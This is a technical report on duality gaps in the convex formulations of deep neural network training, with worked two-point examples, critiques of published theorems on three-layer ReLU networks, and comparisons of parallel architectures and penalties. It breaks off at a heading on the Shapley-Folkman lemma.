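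Their proof averages two functions of cost 1 and shows that the average has a higher cost. For example, the two functions could be ((x₁)₊, 0) and (0, (x₂)₊), on a region that includes points where x₁ and x₂ are both positive. Each needs one neuron per layer with weight 1, so its cost is at most 1. Where both inputs are positive, the average halves each one, so its matrix of derivatives has singular values ½ and ½. Ongie and Parhi show that the product of the two largest singular values of this matrix is at most (R/2)^L. Here the product is ¼, so the average's cost R is at least 2 × 4^(−1/L). This lower bound is 1 for two layers and about 1.26 for three.

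This does not by itself prove that any training set has a gap, because a training set fixes a function at only finitely many points, and a function with a smaller regularization penalty may agree with the average at all of them. The theorem also leaves out networks with one output, and linear networks of that kind have no gap.

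## Three-layer ReLU networks worked out on two data points

A standard linear network with one output has no duality gap at any depth, but a three-layer ReLU network has one even on the two-point data set. One can work out the primal and dual optimal values by hand, and they contradict a published theorem.

### The three-layer problem and its dual

A standard three-layer ReLU network with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ produces the outputs ((XW₁)₊W₂)₊W₃. For the minimum-norm problem, Wang and colleagues apply the norm budget t to W₁, as they do for linear networks, so that P is the minimum over t > 0 of t²/2 + P(t), where

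P(t) = minimum of Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖ subject to Σⱼ((XW₁)₊uⱼ)₊aⱼ = Y, ‖W₁‖ ≤ t and ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1

As before, uⱼ and aⱼ are the incoming and output weights of neuron j in the last hidden layer.

Suppose that W₁ is fixed. The last two layers are then a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are the first-layer outputs (XW₁)₊, and such a network has no gap once it is wide enough. Its cost therefore equals a maximum over a matrix Z of multipliers, and

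P(t) = min over ‖W₁‖ ≤ t of max over Z: tr(ZᵀY), subject to ‖Zᵀ((XW₁)₊u)₊‖ ≤ 1 for every ‖u‖ ≤ 1

Exchanging the minimum and the maximum gives the dual:

D(t) = max over Z: tr(ZᵀY), subject to ‖Zᵀ((XW₁)₊u)₊‖ ≤ 1 for every ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and every ‖W₁‖ ≤ t

Only this exchange can create a duality gap, because Z must now satisfy the constraints from all first layers at once instead of from just one.

The bidual is again a network:

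D(t) = minimum of Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖ subject to Σⱼ((XVⱼ)₊uⱼ)₊aⱼ = Y, ‖Vⱼ‖ ≤ t and ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1

The bidual corresponds to a parallel network, in which each branch j has its own first matrix Vⱼ with the full budget t. In the standard network, all neurons in the second hidden layer share one first matrix W₁, so all their features must fit within a single budget. The duality gap is the resulting increase in the optimal objective value. For the same inputs, it can be zero or positive depending on the labels.

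### Labels 1 and −1

The two-point data set has inputs 1 and −1, so W₁ is a single row of numbers. Let p and q be the vectors of first-layer outputs at 1 and −1. Each first-layer neuron responds to only one of the two inputs, so |p|² + |q|² is the squared norm of W₁, which is at most t². Neither p nor q can be zero, because the network would then output zero at that input instead of the label.

A neuron in the second hidden layer with weights u outputs (pᵀu)₊ at one input and (qᵀu)₊ at the other. For a lower bound on the cost, take the multipliers

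λ = (1/|p|, −1/|q|)

The inner product of λ with the neuron's outputs is (pᵀu)₊/|p| − (qᵀu)₊/|q|. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1 and λ satisfies the constraint for every neuron. The penalty on the output weights is therefore at least λᵀy = 1/|p| + 1/|q|. Under the shared budget, this sum is smallest at |p| = |q| = t/√2, where it equals 2√2/t.

A network with two neurons per layer reaches this bound. Its first layer has weights t/√2 and −t/√2, its second layer passes each signal on unchanged, and its output weights are √2/t and −√2/t. So P(t) = 2√2/t, or about 2.83/t. The argument does not depend on the number of neurons, so extra width cannot lower this value.

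In the dual, a single λ must be feasible for all first layers. The choice λ = (1/t, −1/t) is feasible because a neuron's outputs always lie between 0 and t, and it gives the value 2/t. The bidual reaches the same value with one branch per data point, one with first-layer weight t and output weight 1/t, and the other with −t and −1/t. Hence D(t) = 2/t, and the gap is about 0.83/t.

Minimising these values over t gives bounds on the original objective. The best standard network has P = 3, with two non-zero weights in each layer, all equal to 1 or −1. The lower bound is 2.38, at t = 1.26. P and the lower bound match those of the three-layer linear network that copies two numbers, for the same reason.

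The gap remains when the network need not fit the labels exactly. With half the squared error as the loss and a penalty β = 0.1, the best standard three-layer network outputs about 0.896 and −0.896 and has an objective of 0.290. Taking the dual for each t and then minimising over t gives a lower bound of 0.232. With two layers, P and D were both 0.19. Above β ≈ 0.40 the best standard network is the zero network, but the optimal outputs of the relaxed problem stay non-zero until β = 0.5. The gap is closed from there on, with both values equal to 1.

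### Labels 1 and 1

If the second label is 1 instead, the standard network can split its first layer as before, but a single neuron in the second hidden layer can take input from both halves. With u = (1/√2, 1/√2), this neuron outputs t/2 at each input, so an output weight of 2/t fits both labels. In the dual, λ = (1/t, 1/t) is admissible because any neuron's outputs at the two inputs sum to at most t. The dual value is also 2/t, so there is no gap.

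The function that fits the labels (1, 1) is |x|, and the one that fits (1, −1) is x. The straight line has the duality gap because a single neuron in the last hidden layer cannot give outputs of opposite signs. Fitting the line therefore takes two neurons in that layer, each of which can use only part of the first layer.

A picture makes the difference clearer. Fix t and plot the pairs of outputs (z₁, z₂) that a standard network can produce with output weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For opposite signs and a fixed first layer, the boundary is the straight segment from (|p|, 0) to (0, −|q|). The length of this segment is t if the network uses its whole budget. As the split between p and q varies, the segment moves like a ladder sliding down a wall, and the region that it sweeps out has a boundary that bends inwards:

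|z₁|^(2/3) + |z₂|^(2/3) = t^(2/3)

The bidual can combine the ends of different ladders, so its region extends to the segment from (t, 0) to (0, −t). For equal signs, a fixed first layer gives a quarter of an ellipse with half-axes |p| and |q|. Together these quarter-ellipses fill the triangle z₁ + z₂ ≤ t, so the bidual does not enlarge the region.

For labels y₁ > 0 and −y₂ < 0 the picture gives

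P(t) = (y₁^(2/3) + y₂^(2/3))^(3/2)/t and D(t) = (y₁ + y₂)/t

The ratio of the two is largest, at √2, when the labels have equal size. It is still 1.22 for the labels 1 and −0.1, and 1.06 for 1 and −0.01.

The example also covers a case that Ongie and Parhi's theorem on the cost of functions does not, because the theorem requires at least two inputs and two outputs. With three layers, the functions (x)₊ and −(−x)₊ each have cost at most 3/2. Their average is x/2, and any three-layer network that computes it has cost at least 1.89, because it must output ½ and −½ at the two training points. So the set of functions that three-layer ReLU networks can represent with cost at most a given bound need not be convex, even with one input and one output.

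### Two perpendicular inputs

The inputs 1 and −1 are a special case because no first-layer neuron responds to both. The next example uses the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so X is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and keeps one output. This data set is whitened in Wang and colleagues' sense, XXᵀ = I, which means the inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. The two rows of W₁ can be chosen independently, so one first-layer neuron can respond to both inputs.

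With labels 1 and −1, this freedom does not help. The lower bound used only two facts, which still hold: p and q have no negative entries, and |p|² + |q|² is at most t². So P(t) is again 2√2/t and D(t) is again 2/t. A linear network fits the same labels with an objective value of √2/t and no gap, since one linear neuron can output a positive number on one data point and a negative number on the other.

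When both labels are 1, it helps for the two data points to share a first-layer neuron. A neuron with weight t/√2 on each input outputs t/√2 at both points, and an output weight of √2/t then fits both labels. The dual value is also √2/t, because the outputs of any neuron now form a vector of length at most t.

| Inputs | Labels | P(1) | D(1) | Minimum-norm objective P | Lower bound on P from D(t) |
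|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1, −1 | 2.83 | 2 | 3 | 2.38 |
| 1 and −1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, −1 | 2.83 | 2 | 3 | 2.38 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

### The rank-one theorem

The two-point data set with labels 1 and −1 is a counterexample to a theorem as stated by Wang and colleagues, which says that P(t) = D(t) for a three-layer ReLU network with one output whenever the data matrix has rank one. The data matrix here is a single column, so it has rank one, but P(t) = 2√2/t and D(t) = 2/t.

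It also gives a formula for the optimal weights, and the formula shows where the trouble lies. In rank-one data, every input is a multiple sᵢg of one vector g, which we can take to have length 1. Let λ be an optimal solution of the dual and define

m₊ = sum of λᵢsᵢ over the inputs with sᵢ > 0, and m₋ = sum of λᵢ|sᵢ| over the inputs with sᵢ < 0

According to the theorem, the optimal first matrix is tgρᵀ if |m₊| > |m₋| and −tgρᵀ if |m₊| < |m₋|. Here ρ is a unit vector with nonnegative entries, and it is also the weight vector of the neuron in the second hidden layer.

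For the two-point data set, g is the number 1, so all the first-layer weights have the same sign. The first-layer neurons are then all off at the same input, and the network outputs zero there whatever its later layers do, although the label is 1 or −1. The formula also doesn't determine which input this is. The optimal λ is (1/t, −1/t), so |m₊| and |m₋| are both 1/t, and the sign of their difference is zero. Read literally, the formula sets the whole first layer to zero.

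The individual steps of the proof hold up, apart from slips in notation. It looks for the single branch, with first matrix W₁ and second-layer weights u, whose outputs have the largest inner product with λ:

1. The first-layer outputs split into a part for the inputs with positive sᵢ and a part for those with negative sᵢ, and no neuron belongs to both.
2. If m₊ and m₋ have opposite signs, the best u reads only one of the two parts. If they have the same sign, the best u combines them.
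3. In either case, the inner product is at most t times the larger of |m₊| and |m₋|, and the first matrix in the formula attains this.

The proof lacks a step from the best branch back to a network that fits the labels. If there is only one best branch, fitting the output weight is enough. If |m₊| = |m₋| and the signs differ, there are two kinds of best branch, one for each side of zero, and the bidual needs both. Each uses the whole budget t, so a standard network can't contain both at that budget and can't attain the dual value.

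Such ties are the rule, not a coincidence of the numbers 1 and −1. A ReLU network without biases can fit rank-one data only if the labels are αsᵢ on the positive side and β|sᵢ| on the negative side, for some numbers α and β. The dual problem then reduces to

maximise αm₊ + βm₋, subject to |m₊| ≤ 1/t and |m₋| ≤ 1/t

If α and β are both non-zero, m₊ and m₋ reach their limits at the optimum, and there is a tie. The standard problem reduces in the same way to the two-point problem with labels α and β, which gives the gap for all rank-one data with one output. D(t) is (|α| + |β|)/t. P(t) equals D(t) unless α and β have opposite signs, in which case P(t) is (|α|^(2/3) + |β|^(2/3))^(3/2)/t.

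The theorem and its weight formula are correct when all the inputs lie on one side of zero, because then only one of m₊ and m₋ exists. P(t) and D(t) are also equal when α and β have the same sign, but the weight formula can still fail. For example, with labels 1 and 1 there is again a tie, and a first layer whose weights all have one sign misses one of the labels. The optimal first layer has weights of both signs.

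Ergen and Pilanci had earlier claimed closed forms for the optimal weights of deep ReLU networks on rank-one and whitened data. Their networks are sums of branches. If the branches' budgets are fixed, a tie between the two best branches does no harm, because the network can include both. An argument about best branches therefore suits their architecture better than it suits the standard architecture.

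The rank-one claim remains in the published paper and in Wang and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR website. They do not appear to have published a correction.

### The claim about whitened data

A preprint from June 2022 also contained a claim in the opposite direction. In its abstract, Wang and colleagues wrote that the gap is non-zero for three-layer ReLU networks on whitened data. The theorem behind this covers data with XXᵀ = I and a label matrix Y whose columns y₁, …, y_c are perpendicular. Write y⁺ for the positive entries of a column and y⁻ for the sizes of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. The stated values are

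P(t) = (1/t) (Σⱼ (‖yⱼ⁺‖^(2/3) + ‖yⱼ⁻‖^(2/3)))^(3/2) and D(t) = (1/t) Σⱼ (‖yⱼ⁺‖ + ‖yⱼ⁻‖)

For the identity matrix with labels 1 and −1, these give 2√2/t and 2/t, as in the table.

The proof of the formula for P(t) does not work as written. For a fixed first layer, let g(z) be the largest inner product between a vector z and the outputs of a second-layer neuron. A lemma states that, for z of length 1, every admissible λ has an inner product with z of at most 1/g(z). Its proof instead shows that some admissible λ has an inner product with z of at least 1/g(z). The main argument then uses the lemma to bound the cost from above and minimises that upper bound, which can't show that every network has at least that cost.

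For one output, the repair is short. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be y⁺ and y⁻ scaled to length 1, and take

λ = z⁺/g(z⁺) − z⁻/g(z⁻)

This is the general form of the multiplier (1/|p|, −1/|q|). A neuron's outputs are never negative, so its inner product with λ is again a difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, so λ is admissible. The objective is therefore at least ‖y⁺‖/g(z⁺) + ‖y⁻‖/g(z⁻). Since z⁺ and z⁻ are perpendicular, g(z⁺)² + g(z⁻)² ≤ t², and minimising the bound under this constraint gives the stated P(t). So with one output and whitened data, a standard three-layer ReLU network has a gap exactly when the labels include both positive and negative numbers.

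With several outputs, the formulas can fail. Let X be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and let the two examples have the labels (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that the columns of Y are perpendicular. At t = 1 the formulas give P = 5.89 and D = 3.41. The true optimal values are P = 4, which a standard network attains by fitting the labels with the identity divided by √2 as its first layer, and D = 2.83, which two branches attain by fitting them with one branch per example. The formulas fail because their proof requires the positive and negative parts of all the columns to be perpendicular to one another, and here both columns are positive on the first example. A gap still exists, but it is smaller than the one the formulas give.

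The published version leaves out the whitened-data claim. The preprint's table comparing architectures lists the gap of standard three-layer ReLU networks as known and non-zero, but the published table leaves the gap uncharacterised for standard ReLU networks of three or more layers. The faults in the proof may explain the change, though the abstract was right that whitened data can have a gap. The published version still contains a false statement about standard ReLU networks.

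### More than three layers

The two-point data set also gives a gap at every greater depth. Let the network have L ≥ 4 layers, with the cap t on each of the first L − 2 matrices. In the bidual, each branch can pass its signal through these layers with the full gain t^(L−2), and the multipliers (1, −1)/t^(L−2) prove that no lower objective value is possible. So D(t) = 2/t^(L−2).

In the standard network, the first matrix has to divide its norm between p and q, as before. The second matrix has to divide its norm as well, because no first-layer neuron responds to both inputs, so the two signals pass through different rows of W₂. Let the norms of these two sets of rows be r₊ and r₋, with r₊² + r₋² ≤ t². After the second layer, the signals have lengths of at most r₊|p| and r₋|q|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these two bounds add up to at most t², so the sum of their reciprocals is at least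 4/t². Each further early matrix can lengthen a signal by a factor of at most t, and the multiplier argument from three layers applies to the signals that reach the last hidden layer. Hence

P(t) ≥ 4/t^(L−2) = 2D(t)

for every L ≥ 4 and every width. For four layers the bound is exact, since a network that keeps the two signals apart and divides each early matrix equally reaches it. In the original objective, P is then 4 and the lower bound 2.83. For five layers, the same construction costs 5.66/t³, so P(1) lies between 4 and 5.66, compared with D(1) = 2.

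These examples show that standard ReLU networks with one input and one output can have a duality gap at any depth of three layers or more. They do not give the size of the gap for an arbitrary data set, and no general formula seems to exist. The closed forms above require rank-one or whitened data, for which the possible first-layer outputs are easy to describe. For other inputs, they depend on the activation patterns of two successive layers.

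Later papers on deeper networks have mostly studied parallel networks instead. Kim and colleagues consider a sum of three-layer ReLU branches with a penalty on the cubes of the weight norms. They prove that in an optimal network, the weight vectors of the first-layer neurons can point in only finitely many directions, which the dual solution determines. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* derives the bidual for parallel networks of threshold units, whose outputs jump from one value to another.

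## Proofs that close the gap by changing the architecture or the regulariser

In networks with three or more layers, the norm budget t corrects the mismatch between weight decay and the outputs, but a standard network can still have a gap because the neurons in its last hidden layer share the earlier layers. One can close the gap by giving each of these neurons its own early layers, by penalising shared layers differently, or by using an activation function for which the early layers incur no penalty.

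### Parallel networks

Wang and colleagues proved that parallel networks of any depth L, with linear or ReLU branches, have no gap if the penalty suits the depth. Branch j has its own early matrices W₁ⱼ, W₂ⱼ and so on, a single neuron in its last hidden layer with incoming weights uⱼ, and a vector aⱼ with one output weight per output. The penalty takes the L-th power of each norm instead of the square:

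½ Σⱼ (‖W₁ⱼ‖^L + … + ‖uⱼ‖^L + ‖aⱼ‖^L)

The rescaling for two-layer networks works here too. An optimal branch has equal norms in all its layers and pays L/2 times their product, so one can give uⱼ and all the early matrices norm 1 and let aⱼ carry the whole size:

minimise (L/2) Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖ subject to Σⱼ vⱼaⱼ = Y

Here vⱼ is the vector of outputs of the branch's last hidden neuron on the training data. This is the two-layer problem with a whole branch in place of each neuron. Its dual is

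maximise tr(ZᵀY) subject to ‖Zᵀv‖ ≤ L/2 for every v that a branch with unit norms can produce

The Carathéodory argument for two layers also applies to parallel branches, so the gap is zero once the number of branches reaches a critical value m*, which is at most nc + 1 for n examples and c outputs. The branches need not be wide, because if narrower branches produce fewer vectors v and so raise P, they raise D by the same amount. For linear branches, P and D both equal L/2 times the nuclear norm of X†Y.

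On the two-point data set, a three-layer network can use two branches. The first has weights 1, 1 and 1, and outputs 1 at the input 1 and 0 at the input −1. The second has weights −1, 1 and −1, and outputs −1 at the input −1 and 0 at the input 1. All six weights have size 1, so the penalty is ½ × 6 = 3. In the dual, let Z = (3/2, −3/2). A branch with unit norms outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each input, so its inner product with Z lies between −3/2 and 3/2. The dual value is 3, so P = D = 3. The best standard network under weight decay also has a penalty of 3, but only because all its weights are 1 or −1, whose squares and cubes have the same size.

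The theorem covers the minimum-norm problem, but it extends to training with a penalty because the rescaled penalty is ℓ1-type and the two-layer proof works for any convex loss. With half the squared error as the loss and β = 0.1, the three-layer parallel network has the same objective as a two-layer network with penalty 0.15, so P = D = 0.2775.

They also construct an optimal network from a dual solution Z by collecting the vectors v that reach the limit L/2, then solving a convex problem for the output weights of those branches. This works if all such vectors are kept, but the theorem assumes a finite list, and there can be infinitely many. For example, if both labels are 1 and each branch has two first-layer neurons, every pair (s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1 reaches the limit. A single branch with s = ½ is optimal. A network that uses only s = 1 and s = 0.9 can still fit the labels,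 but its objective value is nine times the optimum.

### Why the penalty has to match the depth

With ordinary weight decay, the same rescaling turns the penalty on a parallel network into

(L/2) Σⱼ‖aⱼ‖^(2/L)

With three or more layers, the convex envelope of this penalty is zero, as in the problem with three scalar weights, so the dual value is 0. On the two-point data set, the two branches still contribute 3 to the objective, and the gap equals P. As L grows, ‖aⱼ‖^(2/L) tends to 1 for every non-zero aⱼ, so weight decay approaches L/2 times the number of active branches.

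Haeffele and Vidal (2017) had already identified the condition that weight decay violates in networks with more than two layers. The network's output and the penalty must both be sums over branches, and scaling all the weights of a branch by some factor must multiply its output and its penalty by the same power of that factor. Weight decay meets this condition for two layers, and the L-th-power penalty meets it for L layers. When the condition holds, any local minimum at which some branch is entirely zero is a global minimum.

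Under weight decay, whose degree does not match the network's, the zero network is a local minimum for every positive β. If all three weights of one branch have size ε, the loss can fall only by an amount proportional to ε³, while weight decay rises in proportion to ε², so the objective increases for small ε. On the two-point data set with β = 0.1, the zero network's objective is 1, while the best network's is 0.290. Under the cubic penalty, the loss falls by about ε³ and the penalty rises by only 0.15ε³, so the zero network is no longer a local minimum.

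Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, object that Haeffele and Vidal's result covers only local minima of this special form, needs too many sub-networks and excludes weight decay. The objection about weight decay is fair only for networks with more than two layers. The objection about local minima has some merit, because training can stop at a local minimum where every branch is active, as on the plateau in the two-layer example.

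### A different penalty for standard linear networks

In *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex*, Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov keep the standard linear network and change only the penalty. In this report's notation, their training objective is

½‖Y − XW₁⋯W_L‖² + (γ/L)(‖XW₁‖_L^L + ‖W₂‖_L^L + … + ‖W_L‖_L^L)

where ‖·‖_L is the Schatten-L norm, so each term in the penalty is the sum of the L-th powers of a matrix's singular values, and γ sets the penalty's strength. For two layers this is weight decay, except that the data matrix X appears in the first term.

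Hölder's inequality explains why the gap closes. A product of L matrices, each measured by its Schatten-L norm, has a nuclear norm no larger than the product of those norms. The whole penalty is therefore at least γ times the nuclear norm of the output matrix, and a balanced factorisation attains this value. If the layers are wide enough, training reduces to

minimise over Z: ½‖Y − Z‖² + γ‖Z‖₁

over the outputs Z that a linear map of X can produce. This problem is convex. Under weight decay, the same inequality gives the exponent 2/L instead of 1, which is the source of the positive gap at three layers. The two results do not conflict, because they concern different penalties on the same network.

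The Frobenius and Schatten penalties differ on the network that copies two numbers, whose three layers are identity matrices. The Frobenius norm of the 2 × 2 identity is √2, and its cube is 2.83. The cube of its Schatten-3 norm is 2, which is also the total penalty on that layer for two separate branches of norm 1. So for linear networks, a Schatten-L penalty on a standard network has the same value as an L-th-power penalty on a parallel one, up to a constant factor. With γ = 0.1, the optimal objective for copying is 0.19 at every depth.

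The theorem also covers layers narrower than the rank of the labels. For example, when a one-neuron bottleneck has to copy two numbers and γ = 0, the best network has an objective of ½, but the usual bidual has the value 0 because it ignores the bottleneck. Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov use a different dual, whose value here is also ½. They attach multipliers to the penalty and keep the loss and the rank limit together in the inner minimisation, which a truncated singular value decomposition solves exactly.

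They assume that γ is smaller than the smallest non-zero singular value of the part of Y that X can explain. The two values also agree for larger γ, since the small singular values then drop out of both problems. For narrow layers, the data matrix in the first term makes the closed form possible. Without it, the penalty for a wide network is γ times the nuclear norm of the product W₁⋯W_L, which is still convex.

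### Path penalties

In their work on three-layer sub-networks, Ergen and Pilanci penalise only the last two weight layers of each sub-network and constrain the earlier matrices to a Frobenius norm of at most 1. Strong duality then holds at any depth, and for three layers they give an explicit convex program. On the two-point data set, P and D are both 2, which equals D(1) for the standard network. In their slides, they list the norm constraint as a limitation and ask whether weight decay is the right way to regularise.

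In *Path Regularization*, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) remove the constraint. A path runs from the input through one neuron in each layer to the output. For each sub-network, they square the product of the weights along every path, add up the squares and take the square root. The penalty is the sum of these roots over the sub-networks. Rescaling again moves the whole penalty onto the output weights, where it becomes a group penalty with one group per sub-network, and strong duality follows.

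They criticise the earlier design because each sub-network had only one neuron in its last hidden layer, which they think makes it no more expressive than a two-layer network. But the sum of sub-networks loses no expressive power, because a standard three-layer network with ten neurons in its last hidden layer is a sum of ten such sub-networks, each with its own copy of the first layer.

For three layers, the convex program lists the activation patterns of both ReLU layers and every combination of signs for the second-layer weights. With m₁ first-layer neurons, m₂ second-layer neurons and data of rank r, the bound on the solving time contains the factor n^(3(m₁+1)r). Three first-layer neurons and rank 10 give n^120. Ergen and Pilanci therefore propose replacing X by a matrix of lower rank. The objective then exceeds the optimum by a factor of at most

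(1 + √(m₁m₂)Rσ/β)²

where σ is the largest singular value they discard and R bounds how fast the loss can change with the outputs. If σ = β, R = 1, m₁ = 3 and m₂ = 1, this factor is about 7.5, so the guarantee is useful only when the discarded singular values are much smaller than β.

The zero gap does not carry over to a single sub-network, which is a standard network. On the two-point data set with two neurons in each hidden layer, the standard network needs a separate first-layer neuron for each input, and its smallest path penalty is √2, about 1.41. With two such sub-networks, each can use both of its first-layer neurons for one input, and the total penalty is 1, which equals the dual value. The gap for the standard network is therefore about 0.41.

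### Can a penalty close the gap for standard ReLU networks?

Matching the regulariser's degree to the network's is not enough to close the gap. If we penalise a standard three-layer ReLU network by half the sum of the cubes of its layers' Frobenius norms, the smallest product of those norms on the two-point data set is 2√2, so P ≈ 4.24. The dual is the same as for the parallel network, so D = 3.

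Schatten-3 norms, which close the gap for linear networks, lower P only to 3.78 here. The inputs have one dimension and the network has one output, so W₁ is a single row and W₃ a single column. The Schatten and Frobenius norms are equal for such matrices, so the change affects only the penalty on the middle layer.

A penalty on absolute path products does close the gap. For three layers, charge

Σᵢⱼ ‖wᵢ‖ |uᵢⱼ| |aⱼ|

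where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of first-layer neuron i, uᵢⱼ connects it to second-layer neuron j, and aⱼ is that neuron's output weight. Put two networks side by side, without connections between them, and scale their output weights by 1/4 and 3/4. The outputs and the penalties both average in those proportions, because no path crosses from one network to the other. Pruning then reduces the second layer to n neurons and leaves each of them at most n first-layer neurons of its own, without raising the penalty. The representation cost is therefore convex for a standard network with n² first-layer and n second-layer neurons, and the bidual is tight. The same argument works at greater depth, with widths that grow as powers of n.

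The table shows the values for three layers on the two-point data set. The path penalty is multiplied by 3/2 to put it on the same scale as the others.

| Architecture | Penalty | P | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Weight decay, no norm budget | 3 | 0 |
| Parallel | Weight decay, no norm budget | 3 | 0 |
| Standard | Cubes of Frobenius norms | 4.24 | 3 |
| Standard | Cubes of Schatten-3 norms | 3.78 | 3 |
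| Parallel | Cubes of Frobenius norms | 3 | 3 |
| Standard | Absolute path products | 3 | 3 |

The path penalty works because it counts a shared first-layer neuron once for every second-layer neuron that uses it. In effect, it penalises a standard network as if each second-layer neuron had a private copy of the layers below, so sharing neurons neither raises nor lowers the penalty. Training a standard architecture with this penalty therefore gives the same optimal value as training a parallel one.

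### One-dimensional inputs

When the inputs are single numbers, one can list every feature that an optimal branch might need. *A Library of Mirrors* (Zeger, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for parallel networks with the L-th-power penalty and unpenalised biases. Training then becomes a Lasso problem, a least-squares fit with an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients of a fixed dictionary of features. The dictionary depends only on the training inputs and the architecture.

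For two-layer ReLU networks, the dictionary consists of 2n ramps, each starting at a training input and rising to the left or to the right. A third layer, with one neuron per layer in each branch, adds on the order of n² capped ramps, which rise between two training inputs and stay flat outside them. Further layers add nothing to the dictionary.

With absolute-value activations, by contrast, the dictionary can keep growing with depth. For training inputs 0 and 1, three layers can produce the function ||x − 1| − 1|, which has a kink at 2, the reflection of 0 about 1. Four layers produce reflections of reflections. ReLU branches with two neurons in the middle layer also produce reflections, but Zeger and colleagues have worked out only part of the dictionary for these branches.

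In networks whose neurons output only 1 or −1, each feature is a step function that switches sign at training inputs. A two-layer feature switches at most once. A feature from a three-layer branch can switch as many times as the branch has first-layer neurons, and further layers of the same width add no new features. If the branches split into further branches, like a tree, a feature can switch as many times as the product of the numbers of neurons in the layers.

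On the two-point data set, the ramp (x + 1)₊ with coefficient 1 and an output bias of −1 fits both labels. A capped ramp between −1 and 1 takes the same values at both points, so greater depth does not help. With β = 0.1 and the penalty scaled so that a coefficient of 1 contributes β, the optimal objective is 0.0975 at every depth.

The optimal network here is a single branch with one neuron per layer, which is also a standard network, so free biases remove the gap that the standard three-layer ReLU network had on this data set. Under the norm budget, a branch's output can change by at most 2t between the two inputs, so P(t) and D(t) are both 1/t, compared with 2.83/t and 2/t without biases. This result does not show whether free biases remove the gap on other data sets. Zeger and colleagues call standard networks the ultimate goal and say that analysing them "appears to be challenging".

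### Threshold, recurrent and spiking networks

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if its input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number does not change its output, so weight decay can shrink all the hidden weights towards zero without changing the fit. The penalty then depends only on the output weights and a trainable amplitude that multiplies the neuron's output. Balancing these two gives an ℓ1-type penalty at every depth. Ergen and colleagues (2023) used this fact to prove strong duality for parallel threshold networks with ordinary weight decay.

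The optimal value is then usually a limit that no network reaches. On the two-point data set, a neuron with hidden weight ε > 0 fires only at the input 1, but at ε = 0 it fires at both inputs. With β = 0.1, the objective approaches 0.19 as ε shrinks to 0 but never reaches it.

*Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) extends the result to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step with the same weights each time. Scaling a neuron's input and recurrent weights together leaves every later output unchanged, although its weights cannot be scaled at one step alone.

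A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which leaks away over time. It fires when the total crosses a threshold, then lowers the total by a reset amount. Scaling the input weights and the reset amount together changes the total but not when the neuron fires, and the leak rate can stay fixed. The proof relies on this scaling, so it fails if the model fixes the reset amount at a constant.

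In both cases the gap is zero once the number of branches reaches a threshold of at most nc + 1, and the bidual is a finite ℓ1 problem over the binary firing patterns that a branch can produce on the training data. If each branch has m neurons in its last hidden layer, the penalty on a pattern's coefficient is β/√m, because the branch spreads its output evenly over those neurons.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. For inputs in general position, threshold networks with two hidden layers of at least n neurons can produce all 2ⁿ of them, which is more than a billion for 30 examples. The optimal training objective then depends only on the labels. If the network has one output and fits the labels exactly, the smallest possible sum of the coefficients' absolute values is the largest positive label plus the absolute value of the most negative one. For any mixture of labels 1 and −1, this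 sum is 2, regardless of the number of examples.

The spiking paper considers only parallel networks, on the grounds that single-branch networks have no convex reformulation, and cites Wang and colleagues for this. Their proof of a gap is for linear networks, though, and threshold networks can avoid the gap. If every neuron in the last hidden layer has its own amplitude, a wide standard network can hold a separate copy of the early layers for each of these neurons. The copies add nothing to the objective in the limit, so the standard network has the same optimal value as the parallel one and no gap.

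### Whether this solves the original problem

These theorems close the gap of a modified problem, whose solutions can differ from those of the original. In the linear example with labels (4, 0) and (0, 1), three layers and β = 0.5, the best standard network under weight decay has singular values 3.68 and 0. The parallel network with the cubic penalty has 3.25 and 0.25, because its penalty is the nuclear norm with strength 0.75. The L-th-power penalty thus removes the preference for low rank that grows with depth under weight decay. Depth still matters for ReLU networks, since deeper branches can produce more features.

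The modified problem does give information about the original one. If the parallel network's minimum-norm value is q, then every standard L-layer network that fits the labels has a weight-decay cost of at least

(L/2)(2q/L)^(2/L)

On the two-point data set, q = 3 gives 2.38, the same lower bound as the norm budget gives.

Computing q can be hard, because checking even one dual matrix includes Max-Cut as a special case at two layers. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether convex formulations speed up the training of deep networks in practice. A crude lower bound on q is easy to get. Branches with unit norms can't produce a vector v longer than the largest singular value of X, so with one output, q is at least (L/2)‖y‖ divided by that singular value. On the two-point data set, this bound is 1.5, half the true value.

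Defenders of the modified problem point out that branched networks are already in use. Wang and colleagues list the image-recognition networks AlexNet, Inception, Xception, SqueezeNet and ResNeXt. These examples show that branching is practical, but the theorem does not cover them, because it needs branches that stay separate from input to output and theirs typically merge again after a few layers. Practitioners also usually train such networks with weight decay rather than an L-th-power regulariser.

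A better defence is that the theorems describe what an optimal network looks like, even when finding one is hard. For one-dimensional inputs, the dictionary gives exactly where an optimal function can bend. In higher dimensions, the dual solution leaves only finitely many possible directions for the first-layer weights. For two-layer networks, Kim and colleagues prove the same for every stationary point, including poor ones where training can stop. The directions at these points come from the duals of smaller convex programs that include only some of the activation patterns.

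## Upper bounds on the size of the gap

Outside the cases worked out so far, there is usually no formula for the gap, but one can sometimes prove that it is small. Most such proofs use the fact that the sum of many non-convex sets is nearly convex.

### The Shapley-Folkman lemma

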